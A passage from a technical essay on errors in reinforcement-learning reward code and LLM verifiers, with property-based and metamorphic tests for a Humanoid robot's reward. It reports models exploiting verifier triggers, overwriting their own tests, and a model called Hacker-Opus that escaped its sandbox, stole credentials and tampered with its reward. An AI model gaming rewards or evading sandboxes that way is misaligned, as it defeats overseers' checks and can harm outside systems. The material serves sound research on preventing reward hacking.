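Under the faulty code, a lap from A to B and back is worth 1. Each later lap starts two steps after the one before, so discounting makes it worth 0.81 times as much, and circling forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. Suppose the agent at A can either go to B or end the episode by stepping to a goal, and from B can only return to A. Whether the bug changes the agent's behavior then depends on the size of the goal's reward. If the goal is worth 100, the agent goes straight there with or without the bug, but if it is worth 5, the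 bug makes the agent circle forever.

Leaving out γ adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the reward at every step, which is a small bonus for being in a state with high potential. Raising γ to 0.99 cuts the bonus for each visit to B from 1 to 0.1, but the discounted bonuses from circling forever still add up to about 5, because later laps are discounted less.

A tester who adds up the logged rewards for a lap without discounting gets −1 for the correct code and 0 for the faulty code, and could easily conclude that the correct code has the bug.

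Shaping can also change behavior when episodes end, because the final term γᵀΦ(s_T) no longer vanishes. For example, suppose an agent is in a hallway with potential 0, with two exits one step away and no discounting. The left exit gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 200, while the right exit gives a reward of 50 and has a potential of 20. With shaping, the left exit yields 200 and the right one 70, so the agent picks the left exit even though it has no real reward. Setting the potential of every final state to 0 restores the correct values of 0 and 50. If all final states instead share a nonzero potential and γ is below 1, the agent can gain by hurrying or stalling, because γᵀ depends on how long the episode lasts.

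These results are all about the best policy, which finite training may never reach. People add shaping because it changes how fast an agent learns, so a bug that leaves the best policy unchanged can still alter a run that stops early. Conversely, the Humanoid's stray bonus for falling is not potential-based, but it is too small to affect the behavior of a robot that can walk.

### Errors that come and go

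Training language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) introduces a different kind of error. A program called a verifier checks each answer, for example by running the model's code on tests, and typically gives a reward of 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The verifier can pass a wrong answer (a false positive) or fail a correct one (a false negative).

Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, purely at random. A correct answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The difference between these averages is J:

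J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate) = 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what such errors do under GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes the answers with positive results more likely. (A positive factor or a constant applied to all the rewards therefore cancels out.) In their simplest model, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

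dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, wrong answers die out, and random errors only slow this down. With a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps. Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate".

They tested the prediction by training a model with 3 billion parameters on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the verifier's results at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After two passes through the data, averaged over five runs, the results were:

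| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear, but the experiment can't confirm that the noisy runs would eventually catch up, because they were still behind when it stopped. With a fixed computing budget, slower learning produces a worse model. According to the same theory, a KL penalty, which the experiment left out, also makes the end point of training depend on J.

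In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The equation suggests this is because most answers are wrong at the starting accuracy, so accepting 70% of wrong answers adds many undeserved rewards to the groups and makes σ large. If we treat all problems as equally hard, the calculated push toward correct answers is about 2.3 times as strong with only false negatives as with only false positives.

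Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a similar tolerance in a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with three tests each. They inverted every test result for randomly chosen groups of answers, and drew the errors afresh each time a problem came up. With 20% of groups inverted, the average validation score was within 1 point of the 89.0 (out of 100) from clean training, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

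Inverting a whole group is a fairly mild error because it exactly reverses the update for that group. If this happens with probability p, the average update is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, so it keeps the correct direction for any p below one half. Errors in individual answers distort the comparison between answers within a group. At a 10% error rate, the model's final score was 86.3 when single answers were inverted and 88.3 when whole groups were, though the first figure comes from only two runs.

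### Errors that always pay

Most coding errors in a verifier are systematic. If the verifier's tests never try an empty list, a program that crashes only on empty lists passes every time. Under random errors with a J of 0.7, a wrong program earns less than a correct one on average, and the difference shows up over enough attempts. But a program that fails only on untested inputs earns the same reward as a correct one every time, so more attempts don't help to distinguish them.

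In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted both kinds of error in a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table gives the share of new sums that two models answered correctly after training.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
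| accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors do some harm, especially to OLMo, but the persistent false positives do far more. The last two rows differ, even though both errors reward a single word, because the models changed their answers in different ways. Under the "Certainly" rule, they opened with "Certainly!" and then mostly did the sum properly. Under the "python" rule, they wrote a snippet of code and made up its output instead of just adding the word to a normal answer.

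Egashira and colleagues explain the difference using two measurements: how much better or worse than average an answer is when it contains the trigger, and how often the model uses the trigger before training. Answers containing "reason step by" or "let me verify" were worse than average by nearly the same amount. But "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the model's answers before training, and rewarding it drove accuracy to about 2%. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and rewarding it had almost no effect because the model stopped using the phrase before it learned to exploit it.

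One model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the bug that destroyed the other two had no effect on it. When the rule rewarded "python" only half the time, the original models stopped exploiting it too.

Persistent false negatives did less harm than persistent false positives, because a model can often learn to avoid false negatives. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and still learned arithmetic, though late. OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which somehow got past the language detector.

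Error rates measured before training would not have predicted these results. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted nearby numbers and limited its accepted errors to one side of the right answer, which halved their range. The modified verifier made strictly fewer mistakes at the start but did more damage, and training with it seems to have led the models to aim too high or too low. The general pattern also appeared in a model with 32 billion parameters, though every test used the same kind of sum and errors that the researchers had designed.

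Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and similarly concluded that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the errors. Errors that the policy cannot exploit may still reduce performance. In one study they cover, wrong answer keys lowered average scores by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. However, the evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

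### Real gaps in real tests

Experiments with planted errors don't show what happens with the errors that verifiers already have. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared two groups of training runs that differed only in the tests that determined the reward. One group used the original MBPP tests, about three per exercise. The other used the extra tests from MBPP+, a later project that generated about 105 per exercise. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the predictions and analysis before the data existed. Preregistration matters here because an experiment with so many possible measurements can easily produce a result by chance.

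The main model had 1.5 billion parameters. Each group had 5 runs with different random seeds, and each run trained for 400 steps on the same 250 exercises. Zhang then used the extra tests to score all the models on 292 exercises they had not trained on.

The group with the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward during training, but on the new exercises it scored only 0.20 points below the other group, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points above to 0.74 below. Zhang had decided in advance to call the original tests acceptable if the loss was credibly below 1.5 points, and the result met that threshold. The threshold was generous, because training improved scores by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the set of exercises. The upper bound on the loss is more informative, but a loss that large would still mean the weak tests had removed about a third of the benefit.

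Before training, Zhang had also sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This small audit predicted where false positives would appear during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On exercises the audit had flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

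Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and judged about 48% to be faulty. Many of the rest failed because the extra tests had errors or used inputs that the exercise did not allow. The 8.37 points therefore overstate how much reward went to faulty programs, although that amount is still substantial.

The share of rewarded programs that were false positives did not grow during training. The untrained model already made most of the same mistakes, and training with the weak tests did not correct them. Zhang found no sign of deliberate tricks, such as code written to interfere with the tests, and the wrong programs read like honest attempts. Two other models, with 1 and 1.3 billion parameters, showed the same link between the audit and the false positives. Further 800-step runs on these two models showed no growth in the false-positive share either, though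 the evidence for the smaller model was too weak to rule it out.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition that may explain this. In a simplified model of training with no false negatives, the share q of accepted answers that are wrong grows exactly when

(h − g) · (g − n) + q‖h − g‖² > 0

Here g, h and n are directions in the model's parameter space. Moving along g makes correct answers more likely, moving along h makes wrong answers that pass more likely, and moving along n makes answers that fail more likely. If the wrong programs are almost correct and written in the same way as correct ones, h and g almost coincide. Both terms are then close to zero, and training makes the two kinds of program more common together. Overwriting the tests takes quite different behavior from solving the exercise, so h and g are far apart. The second term is then large,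 and it grows as the exploit becomes more common.

### When cheating spreads

There is evidence that Zhang's reassuring result does not apply to large models. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025, as Zhang acknowledges, that a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks can go on to misbehave much more broadly. In 2026, Anthropic trained Hacker-Opus, a model the size of its Opus models, on 80 of its own training environments that it knew were exploitable. Anthropic considers Hacker-Opus a plausible stand-in for what would happen if a developer made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

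Hacker-Opus learned the exploits, and its misbehavior went beyond them. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. The version from before this training never carried out unauthorized attacks. Hacker-Opus would also tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on making bioweapons when a grader rewarded such advice. But in tests without an obvious grader or a reward for misbehaving, it appeared well-behaved, and the researchers found no evidence that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research.

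The before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the exploits from the effect of so much extra training. That would require training a second copy of the model for just as long on repaired environments, as Zhang did. But training on repaired environments seems unlikely to teach a model to steal an answer key.

The two findings are compatible, most likely because different kinds of behavior earned the undeserved reward. A model rewarded despite forgetting about empty lists learns, at worst, to keep forgetting about them, whereas one rewarded for defeating the check may learn that the check is what matters. Hacker-Opus's written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader, and that aim carries over to other tasks, unlike a mistake about lists. Zhang suggests a similar explanation, noting that the natural false positives lack the meaning of cheating, but does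 not test it.

Model size probably matters as well. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may be unable to find an exploit that a frontier model finds quickly, just as one of Egashira's models never discovered that "python" earned reward. In experiments by Gupta and Joshi, models could overwrite their own tests, but only two of eight learned to do so from reinforcement learning alone. When six models were first trained on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained the hack, two began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and their real performance collapsed. A bug that is harmless for one model may therefore be harmful for its successor, even if the code doesn't change.

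The studies also measured different things. Zhang checked whether the models could still write correct programs, which would not show whether they had become more likely to cheat elsewhere. Training two copies of a large model, one on tests with ordinary gaps and one on repaired tests, and then checking both for misconduct outside programming would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have run that experiment.

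Until then, a team cannot tell from the rewards whether its own verifier accepts wrong answers. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two situations with the same verifier, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the training records look the same, and any alarm based on them alone goes off equally often. To tell the situations apart, the team needs information about correctness from another source, such as a person who reads some of the accepted answers or a second set of tests like the one Zhang used.

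## What can property-based testing establish about reward code?

A tester can find some reward bugs before training starts by running the reward function on many inputs and checking a property, which is a statement that should hold for all of them. For example, a robot lying on the floor gets no bonus for being upright, whatever its total reward should be.

### From one example to many inputs

An ordinary unit test checks a single input whose correct output the programmer already knows. For the Humanoid, a programmer could enter the step worked out by hand earlier and check that the code returns 5.682. Such a test can miss bugs that affect other inputs. *Teralizer* (2025), a paper about turning unit tests into property-based tests, gives a small example. A function for absolute values returns x when x ≥ 0 and −x otherwise, and its only test checks that the absolute value of 0 is 0. If a typing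 error changes the condition to x = 0, the function returns −5 for an input of 5, but the test still passes.

In *QuickCheck*, Claessen and Hughes (2000) presented a Haskell tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. The programmer writes a property as a short function that returns true or false, and QuickCheck calls it with 100 of these inputs. In one of their examples, reversing the list xs followed by the list ys should give the reverse of ys followed by the reverse of xs. When they wrote this property with the two reversed lists in the wrong order, QuickCheck refuted it after one test, with the lists [2] and [−2, 1].

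Random counterexamples can be large, and most of their contents may be irrelevant. Andy Gill, an early user, therefore extended QuickCheck to look for smaller ones, a process testers now call shrinking. Given a failing input, the tool tries simpler variants, such as one branch of a tree in place of the whole tree, and keeps a variant that still fails. A step of the Humanoid depends on 47 positions and velocities and 17 torque commands. If a test fails on a random combination of these 64 numbers, shrinking might return 63 of them to neutral values and leave only a torso height of 0.5, showing that the height triggers the failure.

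Hypothesis is the Python counterpart of QuickCheck. An example in its documentation tests a sorting routine on random lists of numbers, checking that the result is in order and contains the same set of values as the input. The evolved program that "sorted" every list by returning an empty one would fail on the first non-empty list. But a routine that dropped repeated values would pass, because the check compares Python sets, which ignore how often a value occurs.

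In April 2026 the Hypothesis project released a collection of 28,928 property-based tests from 1,529 code repositories. The average test exercises about 30 lines of the user's code, so a reward function with a handful of terms is a typical size for this kind of testing.

### Three properties of the Humanoid's reward

The tests below use Hypothesis. The function `take_step` puts the simulated robot in a given state, applies an action, and returns the reward, its separate terms, and the robot's measurements after the action. The `given` line sets the input generators, `assume` discards inputs that don't meet a condition, and `assert` checks that the property holds for the rest.

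```python
@given(states(), actions())
def test_contact(state, action):
    r = take_step(state, action)
    assume(r.squared_force >= 1)
    assert r.contact_cost > 0

@given(fallen_states(), actions())
def test_bonus(state, action):
    r = take_step(state, action)
    assume(r.height < 1.0 or r.height > 2.0)
    assert r.healthy_reward == 0

@given(states(), actions())
def test_sum(state, action):
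    r = take_step(state, action)
    total = (r.healthy_reward + r.forward_reward
             - r.ctrl_cost - r.contact_cost)
    assert abs(r.reward - total) < 1e-9
```

The Humanoid's reward code had two bugs before version 5. The contact cost in version 4 was always zero, and the healthy bonus went to robots that were not healthy. The table shows the result each test would have given for these bugs and two related faults, taken one at a time.

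| Fault | Contact test | Bonus test | Sum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| contact cost always 0 | catches it | misses it | misses it |
| bonus for an unhealthy robot | misses it | catches it, given fallen robots | misses it |
| control cost logged without its weight | misses it | misses it | catches it |
| simulator reports every contact force as 0 | discards every input | misses it | misses it |

The sum test misses both historical reward bugs because the wrong term enters both the reward and the tester's total. It is still worth having because it would have caught the errors in the logged terms that made the Humanoid's bugs harder to investigate. A version for language models would probably also have caught OpenAI's flipped sign, if the mistake was in the line that combined the reward model's score with the KL penalty.

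The last row is the fault that appeared with MuJoCo 2.0. No state from that simulator has a nonzero contact force, so the contact test never reaches its assertion. Hypothesis reports an error when it can't find any input that satisfies an assumption, but a hand-written loop that skips unsuitable states would finish without reporting one. The Ant user argued on GitHub that a robot touching the ground must register some force. That makes a better property because it tests the simulator's output instead of assuming it is sound.

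All three tests can also miss large errors. Code that never gives the healthy bonus would pass them, and so would code that clamps the squared force before applying the weight, because a contact cost of 0.000005 is still positive. The worked example would catch both errors, since the code would return 0.682 or 6.181995, respectively, instead of 5.682. Hand-worked examples are therefore worth keeping even when a tool can generate thousands of inputs.

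### Producing robots that have fallen over

The bonus test needs states in which the robot has fallen. Resetting the environment and taking one step would never produce such a state, even in a million runs. According to the Farama Foundation, the Humanoid starts with its torso at a height of 1.4, well above the healthy minimum of 1.0, and the random noise added at each reset changes this by at most 0.01. Even free fall from rest would lower the torso by only about a millimeter in a single step.

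Recorded episodes are not much better, because by default an episode ends at its first unhealthy state. A robot that falls after 20 steps gives one unhealthy state in 20, and a robot that walks until the time limit gives none.

Claessen and Hughes ran into the same problem with much simpler data. They tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list, and QuickCheck discarded random lists that were not in order. Short lists are far more likely to be in order by accident, so in one run of 100 tests, 49 lists were empty, 32 had one element and only 19 were longer. In a harder example, over 95% of the tests that met the condition were trivial. They say this gives a false sense of security. For the ordered lists, they replaced the condition with a generator that produces only ordered lists. In the harder example, they kept the condition but wrote a generator that built interesting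 inputs, which cut the trivial share to between 20 and 25%.

Code coverage, the share of lines that a test executes, wouldn't reveal the gap. The faulty code gives the bonus whether the robot is standing or lying down, so one upright step can execute every line. *Etna* (2026), which describes a platform for comparing generators, rejects coverage as a measure because higher coverage does not always mean that a test finds more bugs. The platform instead counts how many deliberately planted errors the generated inputs expose.

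A test can produce a fallen robot by writing a low torso height directly into the simulator. The tool by Gross and colleagues already sets environment states before a step, though its purpose is to test trained policies. However, a state written by hand may be physically impossible. If the torso is at 0.3 and the legs still point straight down, the feet are below the floor, and the simulator may respond with enormous contact forces. A property can then fail for reasons that will never arise in training, and diagnosing the failure can take hours.

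It is better to generate the Humanoid's 47 positions and velocities and have the simulator calculate the agent's observation than to generate the observation directly. The observation has 348 numbers, and most of them follow from the others. A generator that picks each one independently could describe a robot high in the air with a heavy load on both feet. Even when generating positions and velocities, the generator has to make sure that the squares of the four position numbers describing the torso's orientation add up to 1.

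The safest way to generate test states is to start from a normal reset and apply random torques until the robot falls. Every state collected this way is reachable, because the simulator has passed through it. Shrinking also works well, because it can remove torques to shorten the sequence that leads to the fall. Random torques produce a lot of flailing and very little running, so the tester should add states from trained policies. It is also best to keep the training settings, including the rule that ends an episode. The bonus code may depend on whether that rule is on, even though switching it off would make fallen states easier to collect.

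A generator can also exclude too many states. The simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground was in a state most testers would have ruled out as absurd. Training reinforces whatever behavior earns reward, so states that are rare under random torques may become common later in training. A tester should therefore exclude only states the simulator can't reach.

### Rounding errors

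Computers store most fractions approximately, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Claessen and Hughes mention that addition is associative for Haskell's integers but not for its floating-point numbers. A sum test that required exact equality could fail on correct code, so the version above allows a difference of 10⁻⁹.

The right tolerance for a test depends on the smallest reward term that matters. A tolerance of 0.01 is small relative to a reward of 5.682, but a test that used it would miss an omitted contact cost until the summed squared forces reached 20,000. A tolerance can also be too small. In the 64-bit arithmetic that Python uses by default, neighboring numbers around 5.7 are about 10⁻¹⁵ apart. In 32-bit arithmetic, which is common on graphics processors, they are about 5 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so a test with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ would repeatedly fail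 on correct code.

The contact test has a similar problem if it is written in the natural way, to require a positive cost for every nonzero force. In 64-bit arithmetic the square of 10⁻¹⁷⁰ rounds to zero, so a tiny enough force gives a cost of exactly zero, and Hypothesis is good at finding such values. The test then fails because the property is wrong, even though the code is correct for every practical purpose. Limiting the test to squared forces of at least 1 avoids this. Claessen and Hughes found the same kind of mistake when they tested a program for matching logical expressions. QuickCheck found no errors in the main algorithm but several in the properties they had written for it.

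### Tests that cannot fail

It is easy to write the bonus test by asking the environment if the robot is healthy:

```python
if not env.is_healthy:
    assert r.healthy_reward == 0
```

Suppose a programmer typed 0.1 instead of 1.0 as the lower limit in `is_healthy`. A robot lying with its torso at 0.3 now counts as healthy, so the reward code gives it the bonus and the test skips it. No generator can expose the error, because the reward code and the test both use `is_healthy` to decide whether a robot is healthy. The earlier version of the test uses the documented limits of 1.0 and 2.0, so it fails on the first robot with its torso at 0.3.

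Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, measured the effect of this mistake in an air traffic control simulator. Aircraft waiting to land fly a racetrack-shaped pattern whose width is twice their turning radius. A property test checked the width to within 6%, but it got the turning radius from the simulator's own code. When Canedo planted an error that lowered the speed from 230 to 200 knots, the pattern shrank by 24%, but the test still passed because the expected width shrank too. When the expected width came from published flight procedures instead, the test caught 8 more of 46 planted errors, with no change to the simulator.

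For a reward function, the safe sources are the written specification and physical facts. A test that reads the contact weight from the program's settings file can't detect a wrong weight in that file. The sum test deliberately takes the terms from the code and only the signs from the specification, so it can check how the terms combine but not whether any of them is right. If the tester copied the signs from the code as well, the test would check almost nothing.

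Independent expected values don't help with a property that nobody thought to write. In the same simulator, an aircraft once circled 8.5 nautical miles from the point it was supposed to fly over. The property tests for waiting aircraft still passed, because they checked only the order of the legs in the holding pattern, never the aircraft's position.

### How many inputs are enough?

If an error affects a share p of all inputs, one random input misses it with probability 1 − p. The probability that n independent inputs all miss it is

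(1 − p)ⁿ

Redwood Research suggested that someone could probably have caught Anthropic's chain-of-thought error, which affected about 8% of episodes, by inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code. The calculation supports this, since the chance of a sample that size missing every affected episode is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same sample would have less than a 1% chance of including an affected episode.

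| Share of inputs affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 29,956 |

A test run that finds no failures is also informative, but less than people tend to assume. After 100 samples with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the share of inputs that violate the property is about 3%. At that rate, a training run with a million episodes could still include about 30,000 bad ones.

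The formula assumes that the person inspecting an input recognizes the error. Redwood Research makes the same point and adds that the inspector would need to know that the chain of thought was not supposed to be there. If an inspector overlooks half of the faulty inputs, the effective share drops from 8% to 4%, and the chance of missing the error in 100 samples rises from 0.02% to 1.7%. An automatic property check applies the same test to every input, which is a good reason to write one even for errors a person could see.

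Errors in training environments also tend to cluster, because one team writes the code for one environment and makes the same mistake in all its episodes. Anthropic's error was confined to three areas of work. If one of a company's 1,000 environments has a bug in every episode but supplies only 0.01% of all episodes, a random sample of 1,000 episodes has about a 10% chance of including a faulty one. A sample of one episode from each environment is certain to include one.

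The general reason is short. Suppose there are n environments of equal size, with faulty shares p₁ to pₙ, and a tester takes one sample from each. The probability of missing the error everywhere is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

For a given average share p, this product is largest when all the shares are equal, and it then equals (1 − p)ⁿ, the same as for random sampling. Any clustering makes it smaller. So sampling each environment works as well as random sampling when errors are evenly spread, and it can work far better when they are clustered.

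Taking one sample per environment can miss bugs when environments differ greatly in size. If one environment supplies 90% of the episodes and a tenth of those are faulty, a single sample from it will probably miss the bug, whereas 100 random samples from all episodes would almost certainly include it. The sensible compromise is to take a few samples from every environment and more from the big ones. Redwood Research notes that a developer may not have a representative sample of episodes before training. Sampling each environment in turn eases this difficulty because it doesn't require a representative sample.

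Dividing inputs into groups helps when the groups match the way the errors arose. In the invented example, random sampling needs about 30,000 episodes to reach a 95% chance of finding the bug, while sampling by environment needs 1,000. Claessen and Hughes cite older research in which grouping made little difference, and they quote the testing researcher Hamlet as saying that 20% more random inputs would cancel its advantage. The example shows that this isn't true in general.

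For property-based tests, p is the share of *generated* inputs that expose the error, and the tester controls it. The bonus bug has a p of 0 with states from a reset and a p of 1 with a generator that produces only fallen robots. Improving the generator therefore does far more than running the test for longer. (Hypothesis does not draw its inputs independently, so the formula is only a rough guide there.)

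### How well does it work in practice?

The best measurements of property-based testing come from ordinary Python software. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) studied 426 programs that use Hypothesis and sorted their property-based tests into 12 categories. They then planted small errors, called mutations, in 40 projects and recorded which tests detected them. The average property-based test found about 50 times as many mutations as the average unit test.

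Unit tests still found more mutations in total. Canedo reports from the full study that the tests detected 1,610 mutations, of which unit tests found 1,365 and property-based tests 467. Unit tests found more in 32 of the 40 projects. They can lead in total while finding fewer per test because the projects have far more of them. The per-test comparison is also biased toward property-based tests, since each one runs on many inputs and probably takes longer to write. Only about one in seven of the detected mutations was caught by both kinds of test, which is a strong argument for using both.

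Ravi and Coblenz also varied the number of random inputs. Of the mutations that property-based tests found, 76% turned up within the first 20 inputs and, according to Canedo, 96% did within 350. So a few hundred inputs are usually enough to find most of what a given test will find. Running the test longer won't expose a bug that appears only when the robot has fallen if the generator never produces a fallen robot.

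It is unclear how far this carries over to reward code. The most effective tests in the study, which checked for exceptions, types or an item's presence in a collection, were over 19 times as effective as the other kinds. Such tests would do little to catch the Humanoid's bugs, which produced ordinary numbers and no crashes. Tests of signs and sums are more relevant to reward code, but their advantage over unit tests may be much smaller.

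Canedo's simulator is physically closer to a robot. Across 366 planted errors, 12 sets of property-based tests caught only 3 that the existing hand-written tests had missed, while the hand-written tests alone caught 64. The property-based tests were still 6 to 33 times as efficient per test. The study covers only one system, and the same person wrote both kinds of test, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight.

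All of this evidence comes from general software. No published study seems to have measured how many bugs property-based tests find in the reward functions of simulated robots. The nearest work is *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which searches for wrong answers that language-model verifiers accept. *ProbTest* (2025) uses Gymnasium environments, but it looks for errors in the behavior of trained agents and takes the reward as given. The tests of reward code that researchers do describe are basic. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) checks that generated code runs and returns output of the right shape and type, and *LARG, Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation* (2023) asks only for tests of whether the reward is positive or negative. A Humanoid with its contact cost stuck at zero would pass the checks on shape and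 type. It would also pass a sign check on the worked step, where the reward is positive both with the bug (6.182) and without it (5.682).

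## How does metamorphic testing check a reward when the right value is unknown?

A tester who doesn't know whether 5.682 or 6.182 is the right reward for a step can still change the step in a known way, run the code again and compare the new reward with the original. If the robot lands twice as hard and the reward stays the same, the contact cost is probably broken.

Such a comparison relies on a metamorphic relation, an idea that goes back to *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), which argued that testers waste the tests that pass. In one of its examples, a program searches for 25 in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly returns position 6. Searches for the neighbors, 18 and 40, should therefore return positions 5 and 7. The program finds neither, because a coding error makes it skip an element whenever it moves to the right half of a list.

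The right positions in a list of seven numbers are easy to find by hand, so the method is more useful for another of their examples, a program that finds the shortest route through a large network. Checking that no shorter route exists is impractical, but if every road runs both ways, the shortest route from a to b must be as long as the shortest route from b to a. If the program returns two different lengths, it is wrong, even if nobody knows the correct length.

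### Source tests and follow-up tests

Testers call the original input the source test and the changed one the follow-up test. In their paper on Gimitest, Gross and colleagues define a metamorphic relation for a program P as a statement of the form

for all x and y: rᵢ(x, y) ⇒ rₒ(P(x), P(y))

Here rᵢ relates the two inputs and rₒ relates the two outputs. For the route program, rᵢ means that y is x with the endpoints swapped, and rₒ means that the two lengths are equal. For a reward function, P is R and each input is a whole step, consisting of the state before, the action and the state after. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (Spieker and Gotlieb, 2019) uses a broader definition that allows more than two inputs. For example, if the shortest route from a to b passes through c, the lengths of the shortest routes from a to c and from c to b must add up to the length of the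 whole route.

If a metamorphic relation follows from the specification, a violation proves that the code is wrong. Code can still satisfy the relation and be wrong, because both outputs may be wrong in the same way. For example, a reward function that always returns 0 satisfies every relation that requires two rewards to be equal or forbids the reward from rising.

### Relations for a walking robot

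The Humanoid's body and reward formula are both left-right symmetrical, so a step and its mirror image should earn the same reward. Suppose a programmer writes the contact cost by copying the line for the right foot and forgets to change "right" to "left". The code then counts the right foot twice and ignores the left. A hard landing on the right foot, with a squared force of 1,000,000, gets a contact cost of 1.0 instead of 0.5, while its mirror image gets 0. If both feet press equally, the total is correct, so a hand-worked example of a symmetrical step would miss the error.

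The reward should also stay the same if the tester moves the whole scene 100 meters forward, because the formula uses speed and not position. Say a programmer forgets to subtract the starting position when calculating the speed:

```
            start at 0 m               start at 100 m
correct:    (0.015 − 0)/0.015 = 1      (100.015 − 100)/0.015 = 1
faulty:     0.015/0.015 = 1            100.015/0.015 ≈ 6,668
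```

The obvious example to work by hand starts at zero, where the faulty code gives the right value. Raising the whole scene, including the floor, is a more debatable test. If the code uses the torso's vertical coordinate as its height, a robot standing on a floor 1 meter up has a height of 2.4 and loses its healthy bonus. That is an error if the specification means height above the ground, but it makes no difference while the floor stays at zero. Turning the scene is not a valid test for this robot, because "forward" is a fixed direction in its world.

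Changing units consistently should not change the reward either. If the tester converts distances to centimeters, the height limits become 100 and 200, and the weight on forward speed becomes 0.0125. If a programmer has hard-coded the limits as 1.0 and 2.0 instead of reading them from the settings, a torso at 140 centimeters counts as unhealthy, and the reward for the worked step drops from 5.682 to 0.682.

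The same idea works for time. The Farama Foundation gives the length of a step as the number of simulator frames multiplied by the length of a frame. Five frames of 0.003 seconds and ten frames of 0.0015 seconds both last 0.015 seconds, so a movement of 0.015 meters should give the same speed in both cases. Code with the frame length fixed at 0.001 seconds, one of the two values on the Humanoid's documentation page, would give 3 meters per second for the five frames and 1.5 for the ten. Because the speeds differ, the tester can tell that something is wrong without knowing which frame length is correct.

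For torque, the relation concerns the order of two rewards, because larger commands to the joints should never raise the reward if all else stays equal. Doubling the 17 commands in the worked step from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the control cost from 0.068 to 0.272 and lowers the reward from 5.682 to 5.478. If the code added the control cost instead of subtracting it, the reward would rise from 5.818 to 6.022. The tester has to call the reward function separately from the simulator, with the same states before and after the action. Rerunning the simulator with larger torques could make the robot walk faster and therefore deserve a higher reward.

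A faulty follow-up test can raise a false alarm. To mirror a step, the tester has to swap the left and right readings and reverse the sign of any sideways lean or twist. Checking that mirroring twice restores the original catches a wrong swap but not a wrong sign, because reversing a sign twice restores it. A safer check is to simulate one step from the original state and one from its mirror image, then confirm that the results are also mirror images. *The Robot Is Not Its Description* (2026) describes a similar precaution in GaugeBench, a test that rewrites a robot's description using different conventions. GaugeBench scores a policy only on rewrites for which the physics, observations and actions have proved equivalent.

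Comparing single steps is also better than comparing whole episodes, because a tester who compared the returns of two mirrored episodes could easily mistake a rounding error for a bug in the reward code. Mirroring a step can change the last digit of the result through rounding. *The Robot Is Not Its Description* points out that over a thousand steps such a difference can change whether a foot touches the ground, and the returns can then differ widely. GaugeBench therefore uses total returns only as a diagnostic.

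### Equivalent answers

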